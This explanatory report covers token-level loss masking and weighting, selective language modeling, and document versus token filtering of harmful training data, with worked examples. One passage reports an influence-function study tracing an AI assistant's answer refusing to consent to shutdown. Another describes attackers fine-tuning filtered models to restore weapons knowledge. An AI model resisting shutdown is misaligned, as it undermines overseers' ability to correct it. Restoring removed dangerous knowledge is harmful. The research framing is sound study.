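# Token-Level Loss Weighting and Masking in Language Model Training

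## How a language model is trained one token at a time

Token-level loss weighting methods train language models by making some words of the training text count more than others, and some not at all. A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, adjusting it to give higher probabilities to the words that actually came next. By default, every word counts equally. Some researchers change this to focus training on words the model can still learn from, and others to expose a model to harmful text without training it to produce such text. Loss masking, the simplest of these methods, leaves chosen words in the text but excludes them from the loss, the score that training tries to lower.

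### Tokens and token losses

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens beforehand. Tokenizers are usually built with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives typical vocabulary sizes of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, enough for most English words to have their own token. Rarer words are split into parts, so a model can process "lower" as "low" and "er" even if the word was absent from the tokenizer's training data. Words in other languages are split more. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a 16-word Spanish sentence becomes 33 tokens, while its 14-word English translation becomes 18. The Spanish word "hondo" (deep)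 is split into "h" and "ondo", so a method that evaluates text token by token must also evaluate such fragments.

Training consists of next-token prediction. At each position the model has all the earlier tokens of the real text and spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. The token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\ell_i = -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

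Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before it, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. A token to which the model gave probability 1 has a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The ordinary training objective is the average over all $N$ tokens:

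$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

For each parameter, the training program works out in which direction a small change would lower this average. Together, these directions make up the gradient. The program moves every parameter a little in its direction, then goes on to the next batch of text.

This example uses the sentence "That idiot stole my bike", counting each word as one token and ignoring the full stop. The probabilities below are invented, but a partly trained model might give similar ones. No word comes before the first, so the model predicts it from a marker that opens the text. All logarithms are natural.

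| Token | Probability | Token loss | Loss × weight, "idiot" at weight 0 | Loss × weight, "idiot" at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That | 0.04 | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| idiot | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0 | 0.69 |
| stole | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| my | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| bike | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Sum | | 17.26 | 10.35 | 11.04 |
| Sum of weights | | 5 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Average | | 3.45 | 2.59 | 2.69 |

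In the ordinary average of 3.45 the insult alone supplies 40% of the total, because the model found it so unlikely. The last two columns give each token a weight $w_i$, the number by which its loss is multiplied before the losses are summed, and divide by the sum of the weights:

$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary objective. Loss masking sets some weights to zero. *RHO-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), on pretraining, and *Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025), on fine-tuning, both define the objective with weights of 0 or 1 and divide by the number of tokens kept. If one of five tokens is masked, dividing by four instead of five makes each remaining token count for a quarter of the average instead of a fifth.

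The average in the table fell from 3.45 to 2.59 although the model did not change. A lower masked loss therefore does not show that a model is better, and losses computed under different masks are not comparable. To compare two models, researchers have to run both on the same held-out text and average the loss over the same tokens.

### A masked token is still there to read

Every token has two roles in training, which Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, call its target role and its context role. In the target role, the model learns to predict the token. In the context role, the model learns to use it to predict what follows. A loss mask affects only the target role. With "idiot" at weight zero, training no longer pushes the model to make that word more likely after "That". But the model still computes its probability for "stole" from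 "That idiot", and the loss on "stole" counts in full. Gradients from later tokens therefore still shape how the model uses the insult as context. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, likewise emphasize that masked tokens stay "fully visible" to the attention mechanism, the part of the model that lets the computation at one token draw on the tokens before it.

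Token removal goes further than masking by replacing the word with a placeholder, so the model neither predicts the word nor reads it. It has to predict "stole" from "That" and a blank. Rathi and Radford (2026) tried both methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Masking keeps the context coherent for the remaining tokens, but it may let the model form some internal representation of the material its developers wanted to keep out. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

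Yuan and colleagues measured how much damage wrong tokens can do through their role as context. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in a training corpus with wrong words that were plausible, according to a small language model, given only the preceding text. In one example, "lead" appears after "My Tasks will". They then trained models on the damaged text, with and without masking the replaced positions, which they knew exactly. They measured damage as the rise in loss on clean held-out text, relative to a model trained on clean text.

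The mask recovered none of the damage. The masked GPT-2 model ended slightly worse than the unmasked one (a recovery of −13%), and with SmolLM2, a newer small model, the two performed about the same. This may be partly because the mask also removed a tenth of all prediction targets. But when Yuan and colleagues put the same wrong words into only the context or only the targets, plausible wrong words did more harm in the context. The masked model no longer had to predict "lead", but it still learned to predict "you to the tasks" from a passage containing "lead". When the researchers instead kept all the losses and marked the unreliable tokens so that the model could use the marks in later predictions, they recovered about 40% of the damage in both models.

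Randomly chosen wrong words, by contrast, did more harm as targets than as context. Masking therefore helps much more with a word that the model should not write than with a word that misleads the model about what follows.

### Where the routine mask comes from

Developers train a language model in stages that differ in which tokens count toward the loss. In the first stage, pretraining, the model starts from random parameters and learns to predict each token in a very large body of general text, mostly from the web, with every token normally given weight 1. Continued pretraining runs the same procedure on an existing model with further text, often from one subject. Much of the research on token weighting uses this second stage because it takes far less computation. Wang and colleagues, for example, took OLMo 1B, an openly published model with one billion parameters, from shortly before the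 end of its original training and reran the last four billion or so tokens with toxic Reddit posts mixed in.

Supervised fine-tuning turns a pretrained model into one that answers requests. Each training example pairs a prompt (an instruction or question, perhaps with some material to work on) with a completion (the answer the developers want). The model is still trained to predict the next token, but prompt tokens normally get a loss weight of 0 and completion tokens a weight of 1, which Pang and colleagues describe as the standard labeling. The model still reads the whole prompt. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a loss on the prompt wastes part of the training signal and can lead the model to memorize prompts instead of learning to respond to them. Prompt masking is a form of loss masking, and common fine-tuning software offers it as a built-in option.

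Prompt tokens can also have a small nonzero weight. Until early January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service had a setting for this weight, with a default of 0.01. OpenAI wrote in its documentation that a small weight could stabilize training when completions were short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found no study that had tested this claim, so they ran one. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three datasets with ten different prompt weights between 0 and 1, sixty runs in all, and tested each resulting model on thirteen benchmarks.

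Prompt weight had no significant relationship with performance on the two datasets whose completions were several times longer than their prompts. The relationship was significant on the third, where prompts averaged about 179 tokens and completions about 15. There, the fitted performance curve rose as the weight increased from zero, peaked at about 0.24 and fell again towards 1. That curve is an average over quite different benchmarks. Scores on some multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks were highest at an intermediate weight, though the gain was under two percentage points. Scores on benchmarks that asked for long answers were highest with the weight near 1, and the gain was around twenty points.

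Small non-zero prompt weights made the training loss more erratic, which contradicts the stability explanation. Huerta-Enochian and Ko attribute the benefit to regularization, meaning that the extra loss kept the model from fitting the short completions too closely. Because the prompts are much longer than the completions, even a small weight can give them a large share of the total. With 179 prompt tokens to 15 completion tokens, a prompt weight of 0.01 gives the prompts about a tenth of the total weight, and 0.24 gives them roughly three quarters.

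### Letting a score set the mask

Prompt masking weights tokens by position alone, giving zero weight to every token before the answer. The methods in the rest of this report instead score each token, usually with another model, and use the scores to decide which tokens count. Masking is old and easy, and the main difficulty is getting good scores.

One purpose of weighting tokens unequally is to learn more from the useful ones. Lin and colleagues continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. They saved a copy after every billion tokens and tracked the losses of about 320,000 held-out tokens across the copies. Only 26% of those tokens showed a notable fall in loss. Another 51% had a low loss throughout (the model had already learned them), 11% kept a high loss, and 12% rose in loss. Uniform weighting looks wasteful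 if only about a quarter of tokens visibly improve, though this count alone is not enough to identify which tokens are worth training on. To select them, Lin and colleagues use selective language modeling, which trains only on the tokens where the model's loss most exceeds that of a second model trained on curated text.

The other purpose is to keep a model from learning to produce harmful material. Wang and colleagues want a model that recognizes toxic language and responds to it sensibly without writing it, so they need the masked tokens to stay visible in the context. Rathi and Radford want a model that lacks a body of knowledge altogether, and they use medicine as a harmless stand-in for something like the making of biological weapons. In their case, visible masked tokens could leak that knowledge to the model.

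For this second purpose, the score generally comes from a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here harmful or harmless. Many classifiers first produce a probability, then flag the token if that probability is above a set threshold. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful tokens that the classifier flagged.

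Suppose 100 tokens in a text of 10,000 are harmful, and a classifier flags 150 tokens, 75 of them correctly. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 75%. It classifies 99% of all tokens correctly, but so does a program that never flags anything. For this reason, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, advise against using accuracy when the class being detected is rare.

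Lowering the threshold catches more harmful tokens but also flags more harmless ones. Except when studying the threshold itself, Rathi and Radford chose the one with the highest F1 score on held-out text. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, and is 60% in the example. It weights precision and recall equally, but a developer doesn't have to. Under loss masking, the model isn't trained to predict a harmless token flagged by mistake but can still read it as context, whereas it is trained to predict a harmful token that the classifier misses.

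## What scoring whole documents misses

Developers who filter training text usually score whole documents instead of tokens. A document is typically a web page, a book or a conversation. The scorer, which can be anything from a word list to a large language model, gives each document a single number. Developers drop every document that scores above a chosen threshold, add other text to keep the corpus the same size, and train a model on it from scratch. Every token in a document therefore gets the same loss weight, 0 or 1. The model never reads the dropped documents, even as context.

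### Filters for weapons knowledge

Two recent projects had good results with filtering whole documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text stripped of biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filter first looks for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining corpus, stay in without further checks. The rest go to a small classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled documents. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model.

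The "strong" version of the filter skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of documents in a shorter final stage of training on higher-quality text. The "weak" version differs only in that final stage, where the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents for training. O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk removing too much rather than too little.

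O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of biology knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. The filtered models scored at chance when they had to complete an answer without seeing the options, and their scores on general benchmarks barely changed. The researchers then tried to restore this knowledge by fine-tuning on the unwanted documents. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards added after training. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. Good documents to fine-tune on may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

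At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of scoring a document, counting two prompts for the same model separately:

| Method | How it scores a document | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A model trained on labeled harmful and harmless text rates it | A small language model |
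| Prompted constitutional classifier | A model checks it against written rules (a "constitution") on weapons content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Prompted classifier, second version | The same, with rules on a different aspect of weapons content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss | Compares its loss under a model specialized in harmful content with its loss under an ordinary model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
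| FastText | Adds up learned evidence from single words and pairs of neighboring words | A very cheap classifier |
| Named entities | Measures how densely names from a list of harmful items occur in it | Text search |

Chen and colleagues call the specialized model in the holdout loss method a "canary model". They made one by fine-tuning on harmful documents and another by putting such documents in the prompt. Both predict weapons text unusually well, so a document whose loss is much lower under a canary model is probably about weapons.

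They had no labeled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The harmless ones answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones answered WMDP questions. The first prompted classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so they scanned it with the small fine-tuned model.

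A model trained on the filtered corpus scored 30.8% on WMDP, compared with 33.7% for one trained on unfiltered text. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering cut the margin over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The drop on WMDP is much larger than the reported error of ±0.4 points, but the unfiltered model knew little about the subject, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

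Chen and colleagues' top-scoring classifier also failed on real data. When they added the prompted classifier as a second step after the fine-tuned one, the trained model's WMDP score rose slightly instead of falling. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test. One likely difference is that web pages often mix harmful and harmless text, while each synthetic document answered a single question and so was probably one or the other throughout.

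### The arithmetic of mixed documents

Take a corpus of 100 documents with 1,000 tokens each, ten of which contain 50 harmful tokens. Dropping those ten documents discards 10,000 tokens to get rid of 500. The document classifier made no mistakes, yet only 5% of the text it removed was harmful, and a tenth of the corpus is gone. If a share $h$ of a dropped document's tokens is harmful, the filter discards

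$$\frac{1-h}{h}$$

harmless tokens for each harmful one. At $h = 0.05$ that is 19. Keeping some of the ten documents saves harmless text but lets harmful tokens through in proportion. The last row of the table uses a token classifier with the mediocre precision of 50% and recall of 75% from the earlier example.

| What training leaves out | Harmful tokens the model learns to predict | Harmless tokens lost |
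|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 0 |
| Five of the ten mixed documents | 250 | 4,750 |
| All ten mixed documents | 0 | 9,500 |
| Tokens that the token classifier flags | 125 | 375 |

Mixed documents are also harder to detect. Many document scores are effectively averages, and a short harmful passage barely moves an average. In the holdout loss method, comparing a document's loss under the two models amounts to computing

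$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i^{\text{ordinary}} - \ell_i^{\text{canary}}\right)$$

over its $n$ tokens. Suppose the canary model's loss is lower by 2 on each harmful token and the same as the ordinary model's everywhere else. A document that is harmful throughout scores 2. One with 50 harmful tokens in 1,000 scores 0.1, which could easily be lost in the ordinary variation between documents. The token differences themselves would still stand out clearly at those 50 positions.

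Replacing the dropped documents restores the size of the corpus but not its mix of subjects. Harmless tokens that share a page with weapons text are more likely than average to be about chemistry or biology, and Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt the model's ordinary knowledge of those sciences. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering raised the loss on medical text, the filters' target, as much as document filtering did, with less harm to biology.

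### Short passages can teach

Evidence from language learning suggests that models learn from passages that a document filter misses, so leftover harmful passages may matter. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, on web pages after filtering out the non-English ones. Their filter also worked on whole documents, and it left about 10 megabytes of French. Some of it was in English pages that quoted a phrase or two, such as "Je ne suis pas un imbecile".

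Radford and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with pairs of English and French sentences, then asked for new translations. They measured quality by BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English, better than some systems built to learn translation without paired examples, though the best of those scored 33.5. It scored only 5 from English into French. GPT-2 had learned a little French, mostly how to read it, from fragments that a page-level filter had missed.

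PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, was trained on a large amount of bilingual text that nobody had included on purpose. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, used a program that tags the language of each token to find training passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of passages did, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence along with its translation, which amounted to more than 30 million translated pairs. In a sample of 100 English-French passages, more than half had nothing to do with translation. Some of these cited names or book titles in the original language, and others were web pages with unrelated text in both languages.

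To measure what the translated sentences contributed, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without the passages that contained them, which made up 0.5% of the training examples. When they left these passages out, they put other bilingual text in their place. The researchers then had the models translate into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt. Without the passages, the score of a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU. The score of an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 24.0 to 22.2, and its losses across test conditions were around two to three points. Both models saw the same amount of text, so the larger one seems to have learned more from less direct evidence of translation.

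In a further run, Briakou and colleagues replaced all the text they had identified as non-English, and the larger model still scored 17.3. They attributed the remaining skill partly to foreign text that their language tagger had missed and partly to similarities between languages that share the Latin alphabet.

These experiments removed or replaced whole training examples, so they do not isolate the effect of the translated sentences. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's parameters, and through them its answers, would change if a given passage were added to the training data. The paper makes this calculation practical for models of up to 52 billion parameters and splits each passage's influence among its tokens. In one test, the researchers took an answer in which an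 AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and searched for the training passages that had contributed most to it. For the largest model, the top result was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a ship's computer begs its crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top results were unrelated articles that shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing".

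The token-level estimates vary a lot within a passage, and the whole effect can come from one phrase or sentence. Some tokens in a passage push the model toward the behavior and others push it away, so dropping the passage removes both. Grosse and colleagues estimated the effects of small changes around the finished model and did not retrain a model to check them. They also searched only a fraction of the training text.

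Learning a language may differ from learning dangerous technical facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, any fragments the filter missed were not enough to raise the models above chance on questions without answer options. But that filter dropped any document with two listed terms anywhere in it, so it caught many short passages and also removed a great deal of other text.

### What document filters removed from web corpora

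The C4 corpus, built from an April 2019 snapshot of the web, is a well-documented example of how much text is lost when whole documents are filtered out. Its makers dropped every page that contained even one word from a list of "bad" words, originally written to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus without this step and compared the two versions. The word list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%).

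The dropped pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that were kept. Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word. If one token in 10,000 were on the list and these tokens were spread at random, a 430-token page would have a 4% chance of being dropped and a 1,400-token page a 13% chance.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the documents dropped by the word-list filter into groups by subject. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, and other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The filter also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labeled African American English and 32% of those labeled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labeled white-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists to filter web text.

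Replacing the word list with a classifier did not solve the problem. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) scored the documents of C4 with Perspective API, a widely used classifier trained on online comments. They filtered the corpus at three thresholds, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on each filtered version. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, meaning that the classifier rated them at least as likely toxic as not, so the strictest filter removed mostly harmless text.

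Filtering the training documents made the model less toxic. Given a toxic prompt and 25 tries, a model trained on unfiltered data produced at least one toxic continuation 87% of the time, and one trained on strictly filtered data did so 41% of the time. But the second model's loss on ordinary web text rose to about that of a model less than a third its size. The loss rose more on text about women than on text about men, and more on African American English than on white-aligned English.

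Some of this damage comes from the scorer, and scoring smaller units would not fix it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) applied five harmful-content filters to single sentences from August 2024 web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. All five removed mentions of Western women more often than mentions of Western men. The word list used to filter C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of women and 2.3% of the mentions of men. A token classifier trained on the same judgments would probably have the same bias, though each mistake would remove a few words instead of a page.

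Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested filters that keep documents resembling a "high-quality" source, which developers might hope would also remove harmful text. The filter modeled on pages popular with Reddit users dropped 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful. The filter modeled on Wikipedia kept more than 90% of the flagged sentences.

### When one score per document is enough

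If the ten bad documents in the earlier example had contained 950 harmful tokens each, dropping them would have removed 9,500 harmful tokens and only 500 harmless ones. Technical papers on dangerous pathogens come close to this, so a document filter loses little harmless text by dropping them whole. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of training documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge. They offer this as a reason document filtering worked so well for them when filtering for toxic text had given other researchers mixed results. Models trained on such text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, even after safety training.

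Document labels also take less work. An annotator can label a page with one judgment, and a text search can clear most of a corpus without a language model. O'Brien and colleagues ran their whole filter in about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. Labeling tokens requires a judgment for every word or word fragment, and many of those judgments depend on the surrounding words. The extra work is hard to justify if most of the harmful text is in documents that are harmful throughout.

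Loss masking is unsuitable for text that should not reach the model even as context. Token removal hides the flagged words, but if a document gives instructions for making a toxin, the model still trains on any step the scorer missed and on the unflagged sentences that explain it. Dropping the whole document removes all of this.

Even then, a filter controls only what the model reads during training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the unwanted subjects, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up, blocked this. An attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts still got the answers under every combination of defenses the researchers tried.

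## Scoring tokens by excess loss against a reference model

A token's loss alone is a poor guide to how useful the token is for making a model learn faster. A high loss may mean that the model still has something to learn, but random characters, typing errors and unguessable names also have high losses. Selective language modeling corrects for this by subtracting the token's loss under a reference model, which is a rough estimate of the loss that training cannot remove. The idea comes from image classification research by Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), who called their score the reducible holdout loss in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*.

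### From held-out loss to a difference of two losses

Mindermann and colleagues scored whole examples, such as a photo $x$ with its label $y$. At each step, they drew a large random batch, scored every example and trained only on the top tenth. Ideally, they would pick the example that most lowers the model's loss on held-out data. Testing this directly would take a training step and a full evaluation for every candidate, so they looked for a formula that predicts the reduction in loss.

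Let $D$ be the data the model has trained on so far and $H$ the held-out set. Write $p(H \mid D)$ for the probability that a model trained on $D$ gives to the correct held-out labels. The best candidate is the one that makes $p(H \mid D,(x,y))$ largest. Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A, turns this around:

$$p(H \mid D,(x,y)) = \frac{p(y \mid x, D, H)\; p(H \mid D)}{p(y \mid x, D)}$$

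This assumes that a photo without its label would not change the model's predictions for other photos. The factor $p(H \mid D)$ is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on the ranking. Taking logarithms of the rest gives a difference of two losses on the candidate itself:

$$\log p(y \mid x, D, H) - \log p(y \mid x, D) = L[y \mid x; D] - L[y \mid x; D, H]$$

The first loss comes from the current model, and the second from a model that has also trained on the held-out set $H$. The formula works because a candidate helps predict the held-out data exactly as much as the held-out data help predict the candidate. If training on $H$ makes a photo's label much easier to predict, the photo and $H$ share some pattern, and the model can learn that pattern from the photo.

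The formula is exact only for an ideal Bayesian learner, which tracks the probability of every possible setting of its parameters. No one can do this for a neural network of useful size, so Mindermann and colleagues made three approximations, the first in two stages. They measured how much each one changed the ranking by comparing the result with the ranking from a group of five networks retrained to convergence after every step, which is close to the ideal but takes a great deal of compute. They tested on images of handwritten digits, a tenth of them with wrong labels. The measure was rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

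| Approximation, each added to those above it | Rank correlation with the stand-in |
|---|---|
| 1a. One network replaces the group of five | 0.75 |
| 1b. The network takes one training step per batch instead of training to convergence | 0.76 |
| 2. The reference model trains only on $H$ and never on $D$ | 0.63 |
| 3. The reference model has a quarter of the parameters | 0.51 |

The final score is $L[y \mid x; D] - L[y \mid x; H]$. The second approximation saves a lot of computation because the reference model scores each example only once, before training starts. Choosing many examples at once also assumes that training on one barely changes the scores of the others. If a batch contains ten near-copies of one useful photo, all ten score high, though training on one would be enough.

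A correlation of 0.51 is weak evidence that the final score approximates the ideal one, although the correlation dropped partly because the compared models trained on different examples and drifted apart. Deng, Cui and Zhu (2023), in *Towards Accelerated Model Training via Bayesian Data Selection*, object that the approximations undermine the theory and that spare data for a reference model are often unavailable. They instead use a general image classifier as the reference and keep an approximate Bayesian treatment of the model in training. On one standard image set, their method reached the target accuracy in 53 passes through the data, compared with 77 for reducible holdout loss and 133 for ordinary training.

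The score has better support from experiments than from the derivation. Mindermann and colleagues randomly switched 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Training on the highest-loss examples ended at 28% accuracy because so many of them had wrong labels, compared with 85% for ordinary training and 91% for selection by reducible holdout loss. Selecting the examples with the lowest reference loss reached only 62%, so neither loss works well alone. On clean data, a reference network with 21 times fewer parameters sped up training at least as much as a full-size one, though it was much less accurate. The reference model may only need to do badly on labels that nobody could predict, which even a small network does.

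Moore and Lewis had used a similar subtraction on text more than a decade earlier, in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2010). They wanted a model of European Parliament speeches and had a much larger collection of news text to add. They scored each news sentence by its average loss under a model of the speeches minus its average loss under a model of the news, and kept the sentences with the lowest scores. Using less than 7% of the news text, they reached a perplexity of 101 on held-out speeches, compared with 135 using all the news text and 124 at best when selecting by the speech model's loss alone. Perplexity is the exponential of the average token loss, so lower is better.

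### Selective language modeling

In RHO-1, Lin and colleagues applied the difference of losses to individual tokens. They acknowledge that their score is mathematically identical to the reducible holdout loss, but they arrived at it by tracking token losses during ordinary training. They trained TinyLlama on maths web pages, fitted a straight line to each held-out token's losses over the run, and measured how far the line rose or fell.

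| Loss over the run | Share of tokens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed low | 51% | Line changed by 0.2 or less, final loss at or below the average |
| Fell | 26% | Line fell by more than 0.2 |
| Rose | 12% | Line rose by more than 0.2 |
| Stayed high | 11% | Line changed by 0.2 or less, final loss above the average |

Many tokens in the two steady groups had losses that fluctuated between checkpoints. Lin and colleagues examined the most erratic tokens and found that most came from messy text such as gibberish, timetables and lists of references, while some were ordinary conjunctions and punctuation marks. These fluctuations can also push a token past the 0.2 threshold by chance, in either direction, so the 26% probably includes some tokens that the model did not really learn.

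Researchers can sort tokens this way only after a training run. To select tokens during the run, they need to predict which losses will fall. Selective language modeling makes this prediction with a model that has already trained on good text, in three steps:

1. Train a reference model on curated text. For mathematics, Lin and colleagues used half a billion tokens, some written by GPT models and some from collections that people had put together. The reference model trained on them three times over. It started from the same base model as the model in training.
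2. Run the reference model over the whole pretraining corpus and record its loss on every token.
3. Train on the corpus. For each batch, compute the excess loss of every token, rank the tokens, and count only the losses of the top share.

The excess loss of token $i$ is its loss under the model in training minus its loss under the reference model:

$$\Delta_i = \ell_i - \ell_i^{\text{ref}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

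Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ssToken*, write it in the second form, as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. An excess loss of 0.7 means that the reference model gave the token about twice the probability that the model in training did. If $k$ is the share of tokens to keep and a batch has $N$ tokens, the selective loss is

$$L_{\text{SLM}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{kN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_k(x_i)\,\ell_i$$

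where $I_k(x_i)$ is 1 if the token's excess loss is in the top share $k$ and 0 otherwise. This is the loss mask from the first section with a score in place of a fixed position. The excess loss only decides which tokens count. Training then lowers their ordinary token loss, and the reference model has no further part in it. Lin and colleagues kept 60% of tokens for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, in batches of about a million tokens. TinyLlama's average score on maths benchmarks ended 16.5 points above that of a copy trained with uniform weights.

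The two models are identical until the reference model trains on the curated maths text. At the start of selective training, a token's excess loss therefore equals the amount by which training on that text lowered its loss. As the model in training learns some of the same things, its loss on the high-scoring tokens falls and other tokens replace them at the top of the ranking.

In the image experiments, the reference model trained on a random sample of the same data as the main model. In RHO-1, it trained on text the developers wanted the main model to be good at. The derivation allows this because $H$ can be any data on which the developers want a low loss. Mindermann and colleagues also suggested using a chosen held-out set to correct bias in the training data. With curated text as $H$, the score estimates how much training on a token would lower the loss on that text.

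Selecting tokens takes less extra computation than selecting whole examples. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, list three sources of extra computation in reducible holdout loss, which selects whole examples: training the reference model, running it over all the training data, and running the main model on candidates that it then discards. Token selection avoids the third, because the model has to process every token anyway as context for later ones, and doing so already produces the losses to rank. For the same reason, masking 40% of the tokens does not save 40% of the computation, so the benefit has to come from learning more for each token processed.

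### An example with five tokens

This example uses five tokens from an imaginary maths forum page, with invented losses. "xq7" is part of a random username, and "Kudos" is a label that the forum prints under each post.

| Token | Loss, model in training | Loss, reference model | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| of | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| hypotenuse | 3.0 | 0.8 | **2.2** |
| xq7 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
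| squared | 2.5 | 1.0 | **1.5** |
| Kudos | 4.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |

If training keeps the top two of the five tokens by excess loss, it keeps "hypotenuse" and "squared", and the selective loss is (3.0 + 2.5) / 2 = 2.75. Ranking by raw loss would have kept "xq7", part of a username, and "Kudos", a piece of website interface text. The word "of" scores low because the model has already learned it, and its excess loss cannot exceed its token loss of 0.2.

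"xq7" is excluded because its loss is high under both models. If a text contains a digit chosen at random, the best possible prediction gives each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth, for a loss of about 2.3. More training cannot lower that loss on new text, and a reference model that has learned that the digits are random has the same loss, so the difference is zero. In general, part of a token's loss comes from what the model has yet to learn and part from the unpredictability of the text. The unpredictable part is in both losses, so subtracting one from the other mostly cancels it. It cancels less well if the reference model is poor, because its loss then includes things it could have learned.

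"Kudos" has a negative score because the reference model does worse on it. The reference model's extra training was on curated text with no forum pages, which lowered the probability it assigns to forum labels.

### What the reference model trained on

The choice of curated text therefore determines which tokens training keeps. In an earlier example, the holdout loss method that Chen and colleagues used to find weapons text computes the same difference of losses, averaged over a document, but its specialized model trained on harmful text, so a high score was a reason to drop the document. In both uses, the score measures only how closely a token resembles the text that the reference model trained on.

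Lin and colleagues saw this drawback in their maths experiments. The model quickly became good at the kind of text that the reference model had trained on, but its loss on the unselected tokens rose significantly. They observed no harm from the rise but suggest keeping some ordinary loss on general text and code as a safeguard, or using several reference models. Some of the unselected tokens are noise, and a higher loss on them does no harm. Others, such as "Kudos" in the example, are normal parts of text that the curators left out.

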